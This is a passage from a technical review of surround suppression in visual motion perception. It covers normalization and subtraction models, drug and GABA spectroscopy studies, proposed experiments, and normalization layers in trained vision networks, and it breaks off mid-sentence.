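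The three changes have different effects across the full set of thresholds, but they may occur together. If the suppressive drive is 25 percent weaker and excitatory pooling is 25 percent wider, the threshold falls by 5 percent at width 1 and by 22 percent at width 12. That is the kind of pattern Schallmo and colleagues found in 2020, and it comes from combining the two changes they had rejected. Faint gratings could help distinguish this combination from a narrower field, because at 3 percent contrast the combination raises the smallest grating's threshold by 16 percent, while the narrower field lowers it by 4 percent. Detecting that difference would require precise thresholds from two groups whose members vary a good deal.

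The narrower attentional field can also fit opposite results. Schallmo and colleagues show that by narrowing it further, to a width of 1 or 2 versus 6 for the comparison group, their model can produce either lower or higher thresholds in autism. They consider this an advantage because one kind of change could then account for the conflicting studies. But they did not manipulate attention in their own study, and they describe its role as speculation. Without a measurement of how widely people spread their attention in each study, the width can be chosen after the fact to explain a result in either direction.

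Another of their results is awkward for normalization more generally. In both groups, the size index for medium and large gratings showed stronger suppression at 3 percent contrast than at 98 percent. The 2018 model and most other accounts of the reversal predict the opposite. Murray (2024) still interprets duration thresholds through normalization and describes versions with a top-down gain term.

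A better test would use a prediction outside the motion task that the rival explanations do not share. Van de Cruys and colleagues chose a tilt illusion, in which vertical stripes seem to lean away from a grating laid over them at a 45-degree tilt. On the normalization account, the tilted grating brings in a suppressive pool that mostly quiets neurons tuned to orientations near its own, which shifts the balance of activity away from that orientation. Weaker normalization should therefore weaken the illusion.

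All 11 autistic adults in the study experienced the illusion, and on average it was slightly stronger for them than for the 12 others, though not significantly (p = 0.31). With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than about one standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest weakening. Van de Cruys and colleagues used overlapping gratings because these have the most direct link to normalization, but suppression from a surround may work differently. The experiment also tested only a reduction in κ, not a change in c₅₀, the other way to weaken normalization.

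Other evidence is mixed. *Autistic adults show preserved normalisation of sensory responses in gaze processing* reports intact normalization in how autistic adults judge where someone is looking. *Reduced Oblique Effect in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders (ASD)* partly supports Rosenberg and colleagues' proposal. Most people judge orientation more precisely for vertical lines than for slanted ones, and the proposal predicts a smaller difference in autism. Autistic children did show a smaller difference, because they were less sensitive to vertical lines. But the proposal also predicts a slight improvement with slanted lines, and the children showed none.

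## What neuron recordings, drugs and brain chemistry show

Several mechanisms could explain the threshold results, so researchers have also looked for the cause of spatial suppression in the brain. If the inhibition account is right, MT neurons should lose about as much sensitivity to large gratings as observers do, and blocking GABA in MT should weaken their surround suppression. A drug that strengthens inhibition should make large gratings especially hard to judge, and people with more GABA in hMT+ should show stronger spatial suppression. Only the last prediction has found support, and only in some studies.

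### Sensitivity in neurons and in behaviour

Liu and colleagues trained two monkeys to report with an eye movement which way a grating had drifted during a 50-millisecond flash. In early tests, as in humans, a larger grating improved the monkeys' performance at 4 percent contrast and worsened it at 100 percent. The researchers then recorded from 165 MT neurons, two to eight at a time, while the monkeys judged full-contrast gratings.

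The researchers measured sensitivity in both neurons and monkeys as d′. They calculated a neuron's d′ by dividing the difference between its average responses to the two directions by the trial-to-trial spread of those responses, and a monkey's from its rates of correct and mistaken reports. The share of the best sensitivity lost with large gratings was 0.48 for behaviour and 0.27 for the average neuron. Since both numbers describe sensitivity at a fixed duration, the gap between them does not depend on the disputed rule for turning responses into thresholds.

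Many neurons showed no surround suppression, and these were often better than the monkey at telling apart the directions of large gratings. Chance variations in the firing of strongly suppressed neurons predicted the monkeys' choices slightly less well than variations in other neurons did (r = −0.14). If the monkeys had relied mostly on the strongly suppressed neurons, those neurons' variations should have predicted the choices especially well.

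The explanation that Liu and colleagues favour starts from noise correlations. A neuron's response to the same grating varies from trial to trial, and nearby neurons tend to vary together. The average correlation between pairs was only about 0.1, but even that much limits what an observer can gain by pooling neurons. Suppose N neurons prefer the same direction, each has sensitivity d, and every pair has a noise correlation of ρ (rho). Averaging their responses gives:

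pooled sensitivity = d · √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

In an invented example, a small grating drives 10 neurons, each with a sensitivity of 1. A large grating drives 100, but surround suppression has cut each one's sensitivity to 0.73. If the neurons' noise were independent, pooled sensitivity would rise from 3.2 to 7.3, making the large grating far easier to judge despite the suppression. With a noise correlation of 0.1 between neurons, pooled sensitivity instead falls from 2.3 to 2.2, because the extra neurons don't quite make up for the sensitivity each one has lost.

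That still falls well short of the monkeys' loss. The recordings also point to shared noise, which does the most harm among neurons with similar preferences because a joint fluctuation then looks like a change in the stimulus. Across 370 pairs, neurons with similar preferences tended to share more noise, and this tendency was stronger when surround suppression was weak than when it was strong (p = 0.03). The weakly suppressed neurons, which are individually best at large gratings, are therefore the least useful to pool. If the correlation among the 100 neurons in the example were 0.2, their pooled sensitivity would drop to 1.6, 30 percent below the value for the small grating.

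Liu and colleagues tested these ingredients in simulated populations built from the measured properties. The decision stage used only neurons with receptive fields near the centre of the grating.

| Simulated population | Share of sensitivity lost |
|---|---|
| All measured properties, read-out within 5 degrees of the centre | 0.48 |
| No noise correlations | 0 |
| Noise correlations, but no surround suppression | 0 |
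| Both, but with no relationship between them | 0.28 |
| All measured properties, read-out within 15 degrees | 0.26 |

The exact match in the first row calls for some caution because the researchers had to extrapolate to neurons farther out than those they recorded. Liu and colleagues also note, in their reply to the journal's reviewers, that the simulations consistently outperformed the monkeys. The narrow read-out is another assumption, though a sensible one. The researchers presented sizes in random order, so the centre contained motion on every trial and the edges only on some, and neurons farther from the centre of gaze seemed to predict choices less well (p = 0.05). The differences between the rows are more informative than the match. They show that, within the model, surround suppression is necessary for the behavioural effect but cannot produce it alone.

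This makes it risky to infer neural suppression from a person's thresholds. Widening the read-out from 5 to 15 degrees nearly halved the simulated effect, although the neurons stayed the same. A person who spreads attention widely, or whose neurons share less noise, could therefore appear to have weak surround suppression. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of less shared noise in older people and people with schizophrenia. They also suggest that magnetic stimulation of hMT+ may have weakened spatial suppression by changing noise correlations. The read-out may also change within one person, since Liu and Pack (2017), in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, report that experience changes how much MT matters for the task.

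The recordings also pose a difficulty for the normalization model, although Schallmo and colleagues cite them in support of its linking rule. The model has no term for noise, and in the monkeys the drop in single-neuron sensitivity explained only part of the drop in performance.

### Strengthening inhibition with lorazepam

Recordings show which neural changes accompany the behaviour, but a drug can change inhibition directly. Lorazepam, a sedative, makes one class of GABA receptor respond more strongly when GABA binds to it, so the drug amplifies inhibition that is already taking place.

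Schallmo and colleagues gave 15 people 1.5 milligrams of lorazepam in one session and a placebo in another, at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which session used the drug. Two hours after the dose, participants began a set of tests, including the motion task. The researchers reasoned that if inhibition causes spatial suppression, the drug should raise thresholds especially for the largest gratings and have little effect on the small ones.

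Lorazepam raised thresholds overall (p = 0.007), and most for smaller gratings (p = 0.020), at both low and high contrast. The size index became less negative (p = 0.023). Schallmo and colleagues concluded that strengthening inhibition had weakened spatial suppression, and that inhibition therefore could not be the direct cause of the suppression.

Tzvetanov draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. On his account, stronger inhibition raises thresholds, and thresholds rose. He objects to treating the size index as a measure of suppression at all, and says the raw thresholds should decide. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this choice:

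| | Placebo | Lorazepam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, small grating | 40 ms | 60 ms | +50% |
| Threshold, large grating | 100 ms | 115 ms | +15% |
| Size index | −0.40 | −0.28 | Closer to zero |

Suppression weakened according to the index, because the large grating now takes 1.9 times as long as the small one instead of 2.5 times. But the thresholds show that the drug impaired perception of both gratings. The conclusion can also depend on whether one compares the thresholds as a ratio or a difference. If the large grating's threshold had risen to 125 milliseconds, the index would still have moved towards zero, to −0.32, but the gap between the two gratings would have grown from 60 to 65 milliseconds.

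Tzvetanov is right that a smaller index doesn't mean weaker inhibition, but the raw thresholds don't point to a stronger surround either. In the 2018 normalization model, increasing the suppressive drive by half would raise thresholds at 98 percent contrast by 46 percent for the smallest grating and 50 percent for the largest. At 3 percent contrast, the increases would be 14 and 41 percent. The threshold always rises more for the larger grating, because the constant σ makes up less of its denominator. Subtraction gives the same ordering whenever the surround removes a larger share of the excitation from the large grating than from the small one. The drug's effects showed the reverse pattern at both contrasts, so it cannot have only strengthened the surround.

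Tzvetanov says stronger inhibition in his model can explain all the thresholds, but that it is hard to infer how much each inhibitory component changed. This is a weak test of the model, because a model with several adjustable kinds of inhibition could explain many different results.

Schallmo and colleagues propose that the drug weakens the signal as though the grating had lost contrast, and perhaps scales down neural responses too. They speculate that the signal weakens at each stage from the retina to the cortex. In the normalization model, losing contrast weakens the response to a small grating much more than the response to a large one. Their explanation therefore fits the results, though they worked it out after seeing the data. It also gives inhibition a large role, because it assumes that stronger inhibition weakens the signal. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one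 specific claim, that extra inhibition throughout the brain mainly hurts the perception of large gratings.

The lorazepam result is much weaker evidence about inhibition within MT. Lorazepam reaches every part of the brain, including the inhibitory neurons that inhibit one another, and in the inhibition-stabilized network described earlier, strengthening every inhibitory connection by a quarter barely changed the index. Sedation may also have affected the results. Participants were right on 98 percent of check trials with the drug and 99 percent with the placebo, which shows that they were awake and following instructions. But a slightly drowsy person could easily pass those trials, because the gratings were large and bold and lasted 333 milliseconds.

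The drug can produce effects that theories of inhibition predict. *Investigating the neurochemistry of the human visual system using magnetic resonance spectroscopy* (Ip and Bridge, 2021) describes a study in which people who took it held one interpretation of an ambiguous moving figure for longer. In models, the switches between interpretations come from groups of neurons that inhibit each other, so stronger inhibition could plausibly slow the switching.

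### Measuring GABA in living brains

People differ in how much GABA their brains contain, and magnetic resonance spectroscopy can estimate the amount without a drug. Hydrogen atoms in different molecules resonate at slightly different frequencies in an MRI scanner, so each chemical adds its own peaks to the signal. GABA is scarce, and its peaks overlap with those of more plentiful chemicals. Ip and Bridge explain that a usable measurement therefore needs several minutes and a large block of tissue, typically about 8 cubic centimetres. The most common method also picks up some larger molecules, so researchers call its result "GABA+".

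The signal combines GABA from all the tissue types and cell compartments in the block. It does not measure how much GABA neurons release when a grating appears, or how strongly other neurons respond to that GABA. So a person with a high reading may not have strong inhibition at the synapses that matter for motion.

Schallmo and colleagues found no significant correlation between GABA+ in hMT+ and either the size index or the suppression of hMT+ responses in the scanner. People with more GABA+ in hMT+ did have lower thresholds on average across all six gratings (r = −0.46, p = 0.030). The researchers had not expected this and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They account for it in their model by lowering the criterion, which changes every threshold but not the size index. This correlation seems at odds with the drug result, where more inhibition went with higher thresholds.

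Two later studies from one laboratory did find the predicted link between GABA and spatial suppression. *Reduction of higher-order occipital GABA and impaired visual perception* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compared healthy people with people who had acute depression, using gratings 2 and 10 degrees across at 50 percent contrast. *GABAergic inhibition in human hMT+ predicts visuo-spatial intelligence* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested only healthy people and found the link in hMT+ but not in early visual cortex. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with more GABA showed stronger spatial suppression.

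| Study | People | Scanner and block of tissue | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schallmo and colleagues | 22 to 27, depending on the test | 3 tesla, 27 cm³ | Not significant; below 0.32 in size |
| Song and colleagues, healthy group | 20 | 7 tesla, 8 cm³ | 0.49 (p = 0.03) |
| Song and colleagues, depressed group | 16 | 7 tesla, 8 cm³ | −0.22 (p = 0.43) |
| Gao and colleagues | 31 | 7 tesla, 8 cm³ | 0.44 (p = 0.01) |

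These results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.49 in 20 people has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.77, and does not differ significantly from a correlation of zero in 25 people. Schallmo and colleagues calculated that their samples could reliably detect only correlations above 0.52 to 0.58, and said they may have missed a weaker one. If the true correlation were 0.45, a study of 22 people would detect it only slightly more than half the time.

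A study of 62 people would detect it about 96 percent of the time. Ip and Bridge cite a study of that size, also by Schallmo's group, that again found no correlation between GABA+ and surround suppression. Based on sample size alone, that result should count for more than any row in the table. However, the positive studies used better equipment. A stronger magnet separates the GABA signal from neighbouring signals more cleanly, and a block of 27 cubic centimetres must include much tissue outside hMT+. Either measurement problem could hide a real correlation.

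Small spectroscopy studies have produced mixed results. Ip and Bridge describe an early study of 13 men, in which those with more GABA+ in early visual cortex were better at judging the orientation of slanted stripes. A follow-up found no such link for GABA+, and only a hint of one after the researchers suppressed the signal from larger molecules. The first study had also linked GABA+ to gamma oscillations, fast rhythms in the activity of cortical neurons, but a later study of 50 people found no correlation between resting GABA and the frequency of these oscillations. This matters because Orekhova and colleagues argued in 2020, based on gamma oscillations, that inhibition drives spatial suppression.

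Even the positive results are not specific to GABA. In the healthy group tested by Song and colleagues, suppression correlated slightly more strongly with glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter (r = 0.53), than with GABA, and people with more of one transmitter tended to have more of the other (r = 0.57). If we use these three correlations to control for glutamate, the correlation between GABA and suppression drops to about 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 20 people. General differences in tissue or scan quality might raise both transmitter readings.

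The results from the depressed group are even harder to explain by inhibition alone. These patients had less GABA in hMT+ than the healthy group and a weaker size index, as the inhibition account predicts. But they also had less glutamate, and GABA did not predict suppression among them. Their index was weaker because they did worse with small gratings, whereas in the earlier study of people who had recovered from depression, it was weaker because they did better with large ones. Weaker inhibition should improve performance with large gratings. Worse performance with small gratings could have many causes, and lorazepam, which strengthens inhibition, produces a similar pattern.

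Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in healthy people. Those with stronger suppression scored higher on a block-design puzzle from an intelligence test (r = 0.59), but higher scores correlated with shorter thresholds for small gratings and did not correlate with thresholds for large ones. If high scorers simply had stronger surround suppression, they should have longer thresholds for large gratings.

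Several other studies have linked GABA to the way a surrounding pattern makes a target's contrast harder to judge, but their results may have little bearing on motion. In 2015, Yazdani and colleagues found no correlation between the contrast and motion measures of surround suppression, and found that only the motion measure changed with age (*Two common psychophysical measures of surround suppression reflect independent neuronal mechanisms*). Even within contrast tasks, a GABA reading alone doesn't determine how strong suppression is. *Visual cortical γ−aminobutyric acid and perceptual suppression in amblyopia* reports that, in people whose vision is much weaker in one eye, the relationship between GABA and suppression differed between the two eyes.

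### Blocking GABA and losing excitation

The most direct test uses animals, because researchers can apply a drug to a small patch of cortex and record from the neurons there. If neighbouring cells suppress an MT neuron by releasing GABA onto it, blocking GABA around that neuron should remove its surround suppression. According to Schallmo and colleagues, Liu and Pack blocked GABA in macaque MT in 2014 and found no effect on suppression. Liu and Pack's 2018 experiment with Miller, described earlier, had a similar result.

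This is better evidence than the lorazepam result because the drug used here acted where the behavioural effect probably arises. It counts heavily against the simplest version of the inhibition account, in which GABA released onto MT neurons causes the suppression. It is weaker evidence against inhibition elsewhere, which could silence the neurons that normally excite the recorded cell, since those neurons may lie beyond the drug's reach. MT could also inherit some suppression from earlier areas.

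In either case, the recorded cell would lose excitation, as Ozeki and colleagues found in cat V1. Sato and colleagues reported in 2016 that divisive normalization in visual cortex has an excitatory basis, which combines division and withdrawn excitation in one account. Schallmo and colleagues also think withdrawn excitation fits their own results better, but they list four animal studies in which inhibition through GABA contributes directly to surround suppression. The studies differ in species, cortical area and the inhibitory cells involved, so both sets of findings could be right for the neurons recorded.

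Evidence that excitation is withdrawn does not rule out inhibition as a cause. *Visual cortical γ−aminobutyric acid and perceptual suppression in amblyopia* mentions that excitation can fall without cortical inhibition if fewer signals arrive from below the cortex. But in the network that Ozeki and colleagues proposed, the loss of excitation begins with a brief burst of inhibition.

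## Measurements that could separate the two

Drug and GABA studies investigate the cause of suppression, which is a separate question from whether the surround divides or subtracts. To answer the second question, an experimenter has to change the suppressive drive while leaving the excitatory drive alone. A single grating is poorly suited to this because changing its size or contrast changes both drives.

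### Separate contrasts for centre and surround

Physiologists avoid the problem by splitting the stimulus into a disc that covers the receptive field and a ring that covers the surround. They keep the ring at one contrast, vary the contrast of the disc, and plot the neuron's response. Then they repeat this with a higher-contrast ring.

The response to the disc alone usually rises with contrast and levels off, much like the gain function in Tadin and Lappin's model, A · cⁿ / (cⁿ + c₅₀ⁿ). Adding a ring could change this curve in three ways. It could divide the response, which lowers the ceiling A and scales the whole curve down (a change in response gain). It could divide the contrast, which raises c₅₀ and shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic contrast axis without changing its shape or ceiling (a change in contrast gain). Or it could subtract the same number of spikes from the response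 at every contrast, down to a minimum of zero.

Take an invented neuron with a ceiling of 50 spikes per second, a c₅₀ of 20 percent and n = 2. Each of the three rings below halves its response to a disc of 40 percent contrast:

| Disc contrast | No ring | Ring divides the response | Ring divides the contrast | Ring subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 25 | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
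| 40% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 47 | 23.5 | 36 | 27 |

Measuring at 40 percent contrast could not distinguish the rings. At 10 percent, a ring that divides the response leaves half of it, while one that subtracts from the response leaves nothing. At 80 percent, a ring that divides the contrast has lost much of its effect.

The normalization formula for motion thresholds makes a definite prediction here. Let the disc have contrast c and the ring contrast g, and suppose the ring adds only to the suppressive drive:

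R = cE / (σ + cS₁ + gS₂)

The ring adds gS₂ to σ. The neuron then responds as though the disc's contrast had dropped from c to cσ / (σ + gS₂), so the curve should shift to the right while its maximum stays the same.

Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, measured such curves in 66 V1 neurons of anaesthetised macaques, using six ring contrasts from 0 to 50 percent. They fitted all three models and scored each by its squared error relative to the neuron's expected variability, adjusted for the number of free parameters. A model whose errors are no larger than the noise should score about 1. The average scores were 2.15 for dividing the response, 2.24 for dividing the contrast and 2.38 for subtracting. Subtraction was the best model for fewer than a quarter of the neurons.

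Cavanaugh and colleagues conclude that the surround acts by division. Their evidence is much better than any set of motion thresholds, but the margin is small. All three models fitted most neurons adequately, and subtraction's average error was only about 11 percent larger than the best model's. Scaling the curve down also fitted slightly better than the sideways shift that the simple formula predicts, and letting the ring do both lowered the score to 1.82. *Mechanisms of Surround Suppression Effect on the Contrast Sensitivity of V1 Neurons* suggests that both kinds of division occur in cat V1, where suppression lowers contrast gain in neurons that prefer coarse patterns and response gain in those that prefer fine ones.

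Cavanaugh and colleagues also point out that large gratings pushed only 2 of 106 neurons below their spontaneous firing rate, which they take as a sign of division. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a large grating still excites the centre and the average neuron lost only 38 percent of its response. Subtracting that much would also have left the firing rate above the spontaneous rate.

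Other kinds of models can produce similar families of curves. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* derives surround effects from a network that represents images with few active units. The network's curves resemble those of macaque neurons, except that they don't level off at high contrast.

### Subtraction that looks like division

The subtractive model that lost this comparison removes spikes at the very last step. Real neurons probably subtract earlier, because excitation and inhibition combine inside the cell before it fires. The response is then closer to:

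R = [E − S]ⁿ

The brackets mean that the result is zero when S exceeds E. Each unit of the stabilized supralinear network works this way.

With n = 3, a realistic power for cat V1, choose S so that it halves a response of 20 spikes per second, and keep it there:

| Without surround | Divide by 2 | Subtract 10 spikes | Subtract, then cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 4.1 |
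| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 23 |
| 80 | 40 | 70 | 53 |

Between 10 and 40 spikes per second, the values in the last column are much closer to those for division than to those for ordinary subtraction. The fraction of the response that remains is (1 − S/E)ⁿ, which changes slowly because a small change in E produces a large change in firing rate. When n = 3, for example, doubling E multiplies the firing rate by eight.

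Noise makes the imitation harder to detect. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second, its spike count has a variance equal to its mean, and the experimenter shows each stimulus five times for 1.5 seconds. The standard error is then about 1.6 spikes per second, roughly half the gap between 20 and 23. Weak responses don't help, because the neuron is nearly silent at both 0.5 and 0.1 spikes per second. High firing rates are the best place to look, if the neuron can reach them.

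Subtraction can produce exactly the same rightward shift as division, so a clean shift of this kind fits either description. If E grows with the logarithm of contrast, subtracting a fixed amount from E is the same as dividing the contrast by a constant, since log c − log 2 = log (c/2).

This may help explain the near tie between subtractive and divisive models in *Filter-based models of suppression in retinal ganglion cells*. Shahidi, Gollisch and colleagues recorded from 607 axolotl, 335 mouse and 370 marmoset cells in isolated retinas while the brightness of the whole screen flickered at random. Both models had one filter for excitation and one for suppression. The researchers fitted them to about seven minutes of recording per cell and tested their predictions on about two minutes of held-out data. The subtractive model was best for 46 percent of cells, the divisive model for 42 percent,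 and a model in which a cell's own spikes suppress it for the other 12 percent.

The subtractive model passes the difference between its two signals through an adjustable version of the curve ln(1 + eˣ). When x is well below zero, this curve is nearly equal to eˣ, so subtracting from x divides the output. The subtractive model could therefore behave like a divisive one when a cell operates in that range.

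The subtractive model did better than the divisive model for slow axolotl cells, by 0.08 to 0.1 bits of information per spike. One such cell fired when its excitatory signal was low and flat but its suppression had just eased. A subtractive model can produce those spikes, but a divisive model has difficulty because dividing a signal near zero leaves it near zero.

After training on random flicker, the divisive model predicted the responses of marmoset cells to a steady flicker that rose from 0 to 100 percent contrast, over a wider range of contrasts than the other models did. Testing with more random flicker would probably have shown this advantage less clearly. Because the flicker always filled the screen, the study cannot show whether a surround by itself divides or subtracts.

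### What a dense grid of sizes and contrasts adds

In *Locomotion Controls Spatial Integration in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Ayaz, Saleem and colleagues (2013) showed mice gratings in every combination of eight sizes and five contrasts, plus a blank screen. A divisive model with eight parameters accounted for more than 80 percent of the explainable variance (the part of a response that repeats across trials) in 99 of 105 V1 neurons. Fitting these 41 responses with eight parameters is a much harder test than fitting six thresholds with seven parameters. One set of parameters per neuron captured both the stronger suppression at high contrast and the shift towards smaller preferred sizes.

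However, Ayaz and colleagues did not fit a subtractive model, so these data do not show whether one would have done nearly as well. They also say that the fit does not identify the mechanism. Some of the fitted values cannot be read as measurements. For one neuron, the model gave the suppressive field a width of 364 degrees, although the largest grating was 60 degrees across. When the field is that much wider than every stimulus, making it both wider and stronger barely changes the predictions, so the data determine only a combination of width and strength.

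The strengths of the driving and suppressive fields also traded off against each other. When the mice ran, surround suppression fell from 38 to 23 percent on the group's index. The ratio of driving to suppressive strength rose by a factor of 1.7 in the median neuron, but the individual strengths changed less consistently, so the ratio is safer to report.

Cavanaugh and colleagues used a grid of sizes and contrasts to test whether the excitatory centre shrinks as contrast rises, as it does in Tadin and Lappin's best model. In 79 monkey V1 neurons, the preferred size at 6 percent contrast was about 2.5 times that at high contrast. A divisive model with fixed widths had a fit score of 0.86, where lower is better. Letting the centre's width change with contrast worsened the score to 1.14 after adjusting for the extra free parameters. A shrinking centre is therefore not needed to explain the change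 in preferred size, though the fixed-width model did allow the strengths of the centre and surround to differ at each contrast.

### Measuring the suppressive pool through behaviour

Behavioural experiments can also change the suppressive drive by itself. Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues (2026), in *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, asked seven observers to find a small striped target on top of a patch of the same stripes (the mask). The target stayed the same size while the mask's radius grew from 0 to 3 degrees in eight steps. In their model, enlarging the mask increases the suppressive drive and leaves the excitatory drive unchanged.

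Each observer completed 14,400 trials. At 5 and 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, the contrast needed to find the target rose with mask size and then levelled off. In the divisive model, the pool's estimated standard deviation was 0.65 degrees for stripes of one cycle per degree, half that at two cycles per degree and a quarter at four. At the centre of gaze, the mask made the target harder to find but its size made no difference. Hassan and colleagues have no settled explanation for this.

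That exception matters because the motion task is usually done at the centre of gaze. A grating would also cover a pool this small long before reaching 12 degrees. If the result carries over to moving gratings, the continued rise in thresholds must come from a later stage with wider pooling, such as hMT+.

The study's method is a good example for motion research to follow. Hassan and colleagues state their full linking rule, in which the observer compares the response to the mask alone with the response to the mask and target together, with a fixed amount of noise and occasional lapses. They also simulated 100 data sets from their most complex fitted model and refitted the model to each one, recovering the pool widths with typical errors of 6 to 14 percent.

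This check, called parameter recovery, shows that the experiment can measure the pool if the model is right. It doesn't test the model, and all six versions that Hassan and colleagues compared were divisive. The estimated width of the pool can also depend on other assumptions. In one version, it was 0.59 degrees for the coarsest stripes. It dropped to 0.31 degrees when they took the observers' contrast sensitivity from a published model instead of fitting it, although the two versions predicted new observers' results about equally well.

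### Why timing matters

The usual models of duration thresholds are static, but a neuron's response to a brief flash is still changing when the flash ends.

Chapman and Denison (2025), in *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model captures perceptual and neural effects*, build time into both drives. The excitatory drive, e, is a weighted sum of recent input, and the weights fade into the past with a time constant τ_E. The suppressive drive, s, pools the recent excitatory drives of all the neurons and fades with a second constant, τ_S. The response, r, then moves towards the normalized value at a speed set by a third constant:

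τ_R · (rate of change of r) = −r + e / (s + σⁿ)

Suppression always lags behind excitation, because it depends on excitation that has already built up. Several of the simulations use 100 milliseconds for τ_E and 50 for τ_S. With those values, 30 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, the excitatory drive has reached 26 percent of its final level and the suppressive drive only 7 percent. After 100 milliseconds, they have reached 63 and 40 percent. Two people with equally strong suppression for a steady grating could therefore differ in their size index if suppression builds up faster in one of them.

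The model also casts doubt on the usual linking rule that evidence grows in proportion to duration. In the simulations, doubling the duration multiplied the total response by only about 1.3 to 1.6. Suppose observers decide when this total reaches a criterion, and need to see a large grating for 1.7 times as long as a small one. The response to the large grating would then be 18 to 30 percent weaker than the response to the small one, whereas the usual rule gives just over 40 percent.

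Contrast curves recorded during long presentations may not describe the response to a 50-millisecond flash. Cavanaugh and colleagues showed each stimulus for 1.5 to 6 seconds and found that after about 3 seconds, neurons preferred gratings 1.8 times as wide as they had at first. Their analysis of this change started 150 milliseconds after onset, by which time most gratings in the motion task have disappeared.

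Chapman and Denison propose using timing to tell division from subtraction. During random flicker, their model neurons respond more after recent stimulation and less after older stimulation, as if the older stimuli inhibited them. After a single flash, the suppressive drive outlasts the excitation but has nothing left to divide, so the response returns to baseline without dipping below it. Subtractive suppression that outlasts excitation should produce a dip. The test requires neurons with enough spontaneous firing for a dip to be visible, and it assumes that the surround does not also divide that firing.

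### Designing the experiment

A motion experiment that could separate the models would start by measuring the widths of the excitatory and suppressive fields independently of the thresholds. The size that gives the largest response is not enough to determine these widths, because the excitatory field can extend beyond it. In one of Cavanaugh and colleagues' neurons, the response peaked at a diameter of 1.3 degrees, but the zone between 1.3 and 2.7 degrees could still excite the cell. Adding a ring in that zone to the best disc cut the response by 20 percent, while adding it to a more distant ring raised the response to about 30 percent of its maximum. Researchers therefore need both discs and rings to separate the two fields. In people, they would have to estimate the widths from masking or brain imaging, with more uncertainty. Without an independent constraint on the widths, a theorist can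 reshape the subtractive surround to match division, as in the six-point example.

The experiment should then test many sizes between 1 and 12 degrees at several contrasts, and include discs and rings whose contrasts are set separately. If the ring only adds to the divisor, it should shift the curve of threshold against log disc contrast sideways. This prediction holds for any rule linking responses to thresholds in which equal responses give equal thresholds, so it avoids much of the dispute about which rule is correct. Onset masking could spoil the prediction, because it may depend on contrast even when the responses are equal.

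For the other comparisons, the researchers need to fix the linking rule in advance. They could measure accuracy with a small grating at several durations, work out how accuracy increases with duration, and use the same rule for every model and contrast.

Before testing anyone, researchers should run model recovery. They simulate the planned experiment many times from each candidate model, with realistic numbers of trials and differences between observers, then fit every model to every simulated data set and count how often the best-fitting model is the one that produced the data. The candidates should include subtraction followed by a power law, since ordinary subtraction is too easy to outperform. Some simulations should use a different linking rule from the one in the fits, to test whether a wrong rule could change which model fits best.

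Suppose division predicts a threshold of 69 milliseconds at some stimulus size and subtraction predicts 80, and each observer's threshold varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.06 log units. Choosing the closer prediction would give the wrong answer about 30 percent of the time with one observer and about 5 percent of the time with the average of ten. If the predictions were 69 and 71 milliseconds, researchers would need about 250 observers to reach the same 5 percent error rate, and would do better to look for another stimulus.

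## What size and contrast curves reveal about a trained vision network

An artificial network is much easier to test than a person or a monkey. It gives the same response each time it receives the same image, and a researcher can show it thousands of gratings in every combination of size and contrast.

If a network trained on natural images or neural recordings develops surround suppression, an optimist would conclude that it has probably learned the brain's own mechanism. Researchers have drawn similar conclusions from how well networks predict neural responses. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites a study that argued for recurrent connections in visual cortex partly because recurrent networks predicted its responses better. Another study emphasised feedforward connections because purely feedforward networks matched the brain best.

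Sceptics reply that many different networks can produce the same curve, just as many models can produce the same thresholds. Researchers can test this objection directly in networks, because the designers know which operations they contain.

### Subtraction and division in a network

A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If a unit has positive weights in the middle of its receptive field and negative weights around them, its response falls when a grating spreads outwards, because the negative weights subtract from the total without any need for separate inhibitory units.

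If every bias is zero and the network represents grey as zero, contrast multiplies every response, however many layers the network has. The reversal therefore cannot occur, just as it cannot when one drive is subtracted from another and both are proportional to contrast.

Biases change this. Let a unit receive an excitatory drive cE and lose 0.3 times the output of a surround unit, which responds only when its own drive, cS, exceeds 0.4:

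R = cE − 0.3 · max(0, cS − 0.4)

In this example, a small grating has E = 1 and S = 1, and a large one has E = 1.5 and S = 4. At a contrast of 0.1, the surround unit has zero output, and enlarging the grating raises the response from 0.10 to 0.15. At a contrast of 1, enlarging it lowers the response from 0.82 to 0.42. The network produces this reversal without division because its surround unit has a threshold. Without the threshold, enlarging the grating would lower the response by 57 percent at both contrasts.

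Division usually enters a network through a normalization layer, which engineers add mainly to make training easier. Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, show that the common types share one formula:

output = (z − m) / √(σ² + v)

Here z is a unit's activity, and m and v are the mean and variance of activity over some set of units. The types differ in which units they include and whether they have the constant σ.

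Layer normalization computes its statistics from all the units in a layer, and group normalization computes them from a subset of the layer's channels (a channel is a set of units that apply the same filter at different positions). Both use the units' responses to the current image, so they divide by the activity it produces. Batch normalization computes its statistics from a batch of images during training, but at test time it uses fixed values from the training data. At that point it only multiplies each unit's activity by one constant and adds another, so it cannot adapt to the contrast of a new image. The added constant acts as a bias and can contribute to a reversal in the way just described.

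In their standard forms, layer and batch normalization have no σ, apart from a tiny value that prevents division by zero. This matters for the size effect. Suppose a grating covers a fraction f of a layer, the active units have a typical activity of ca, and the average activity is zero. A unit at the centre then has the response:

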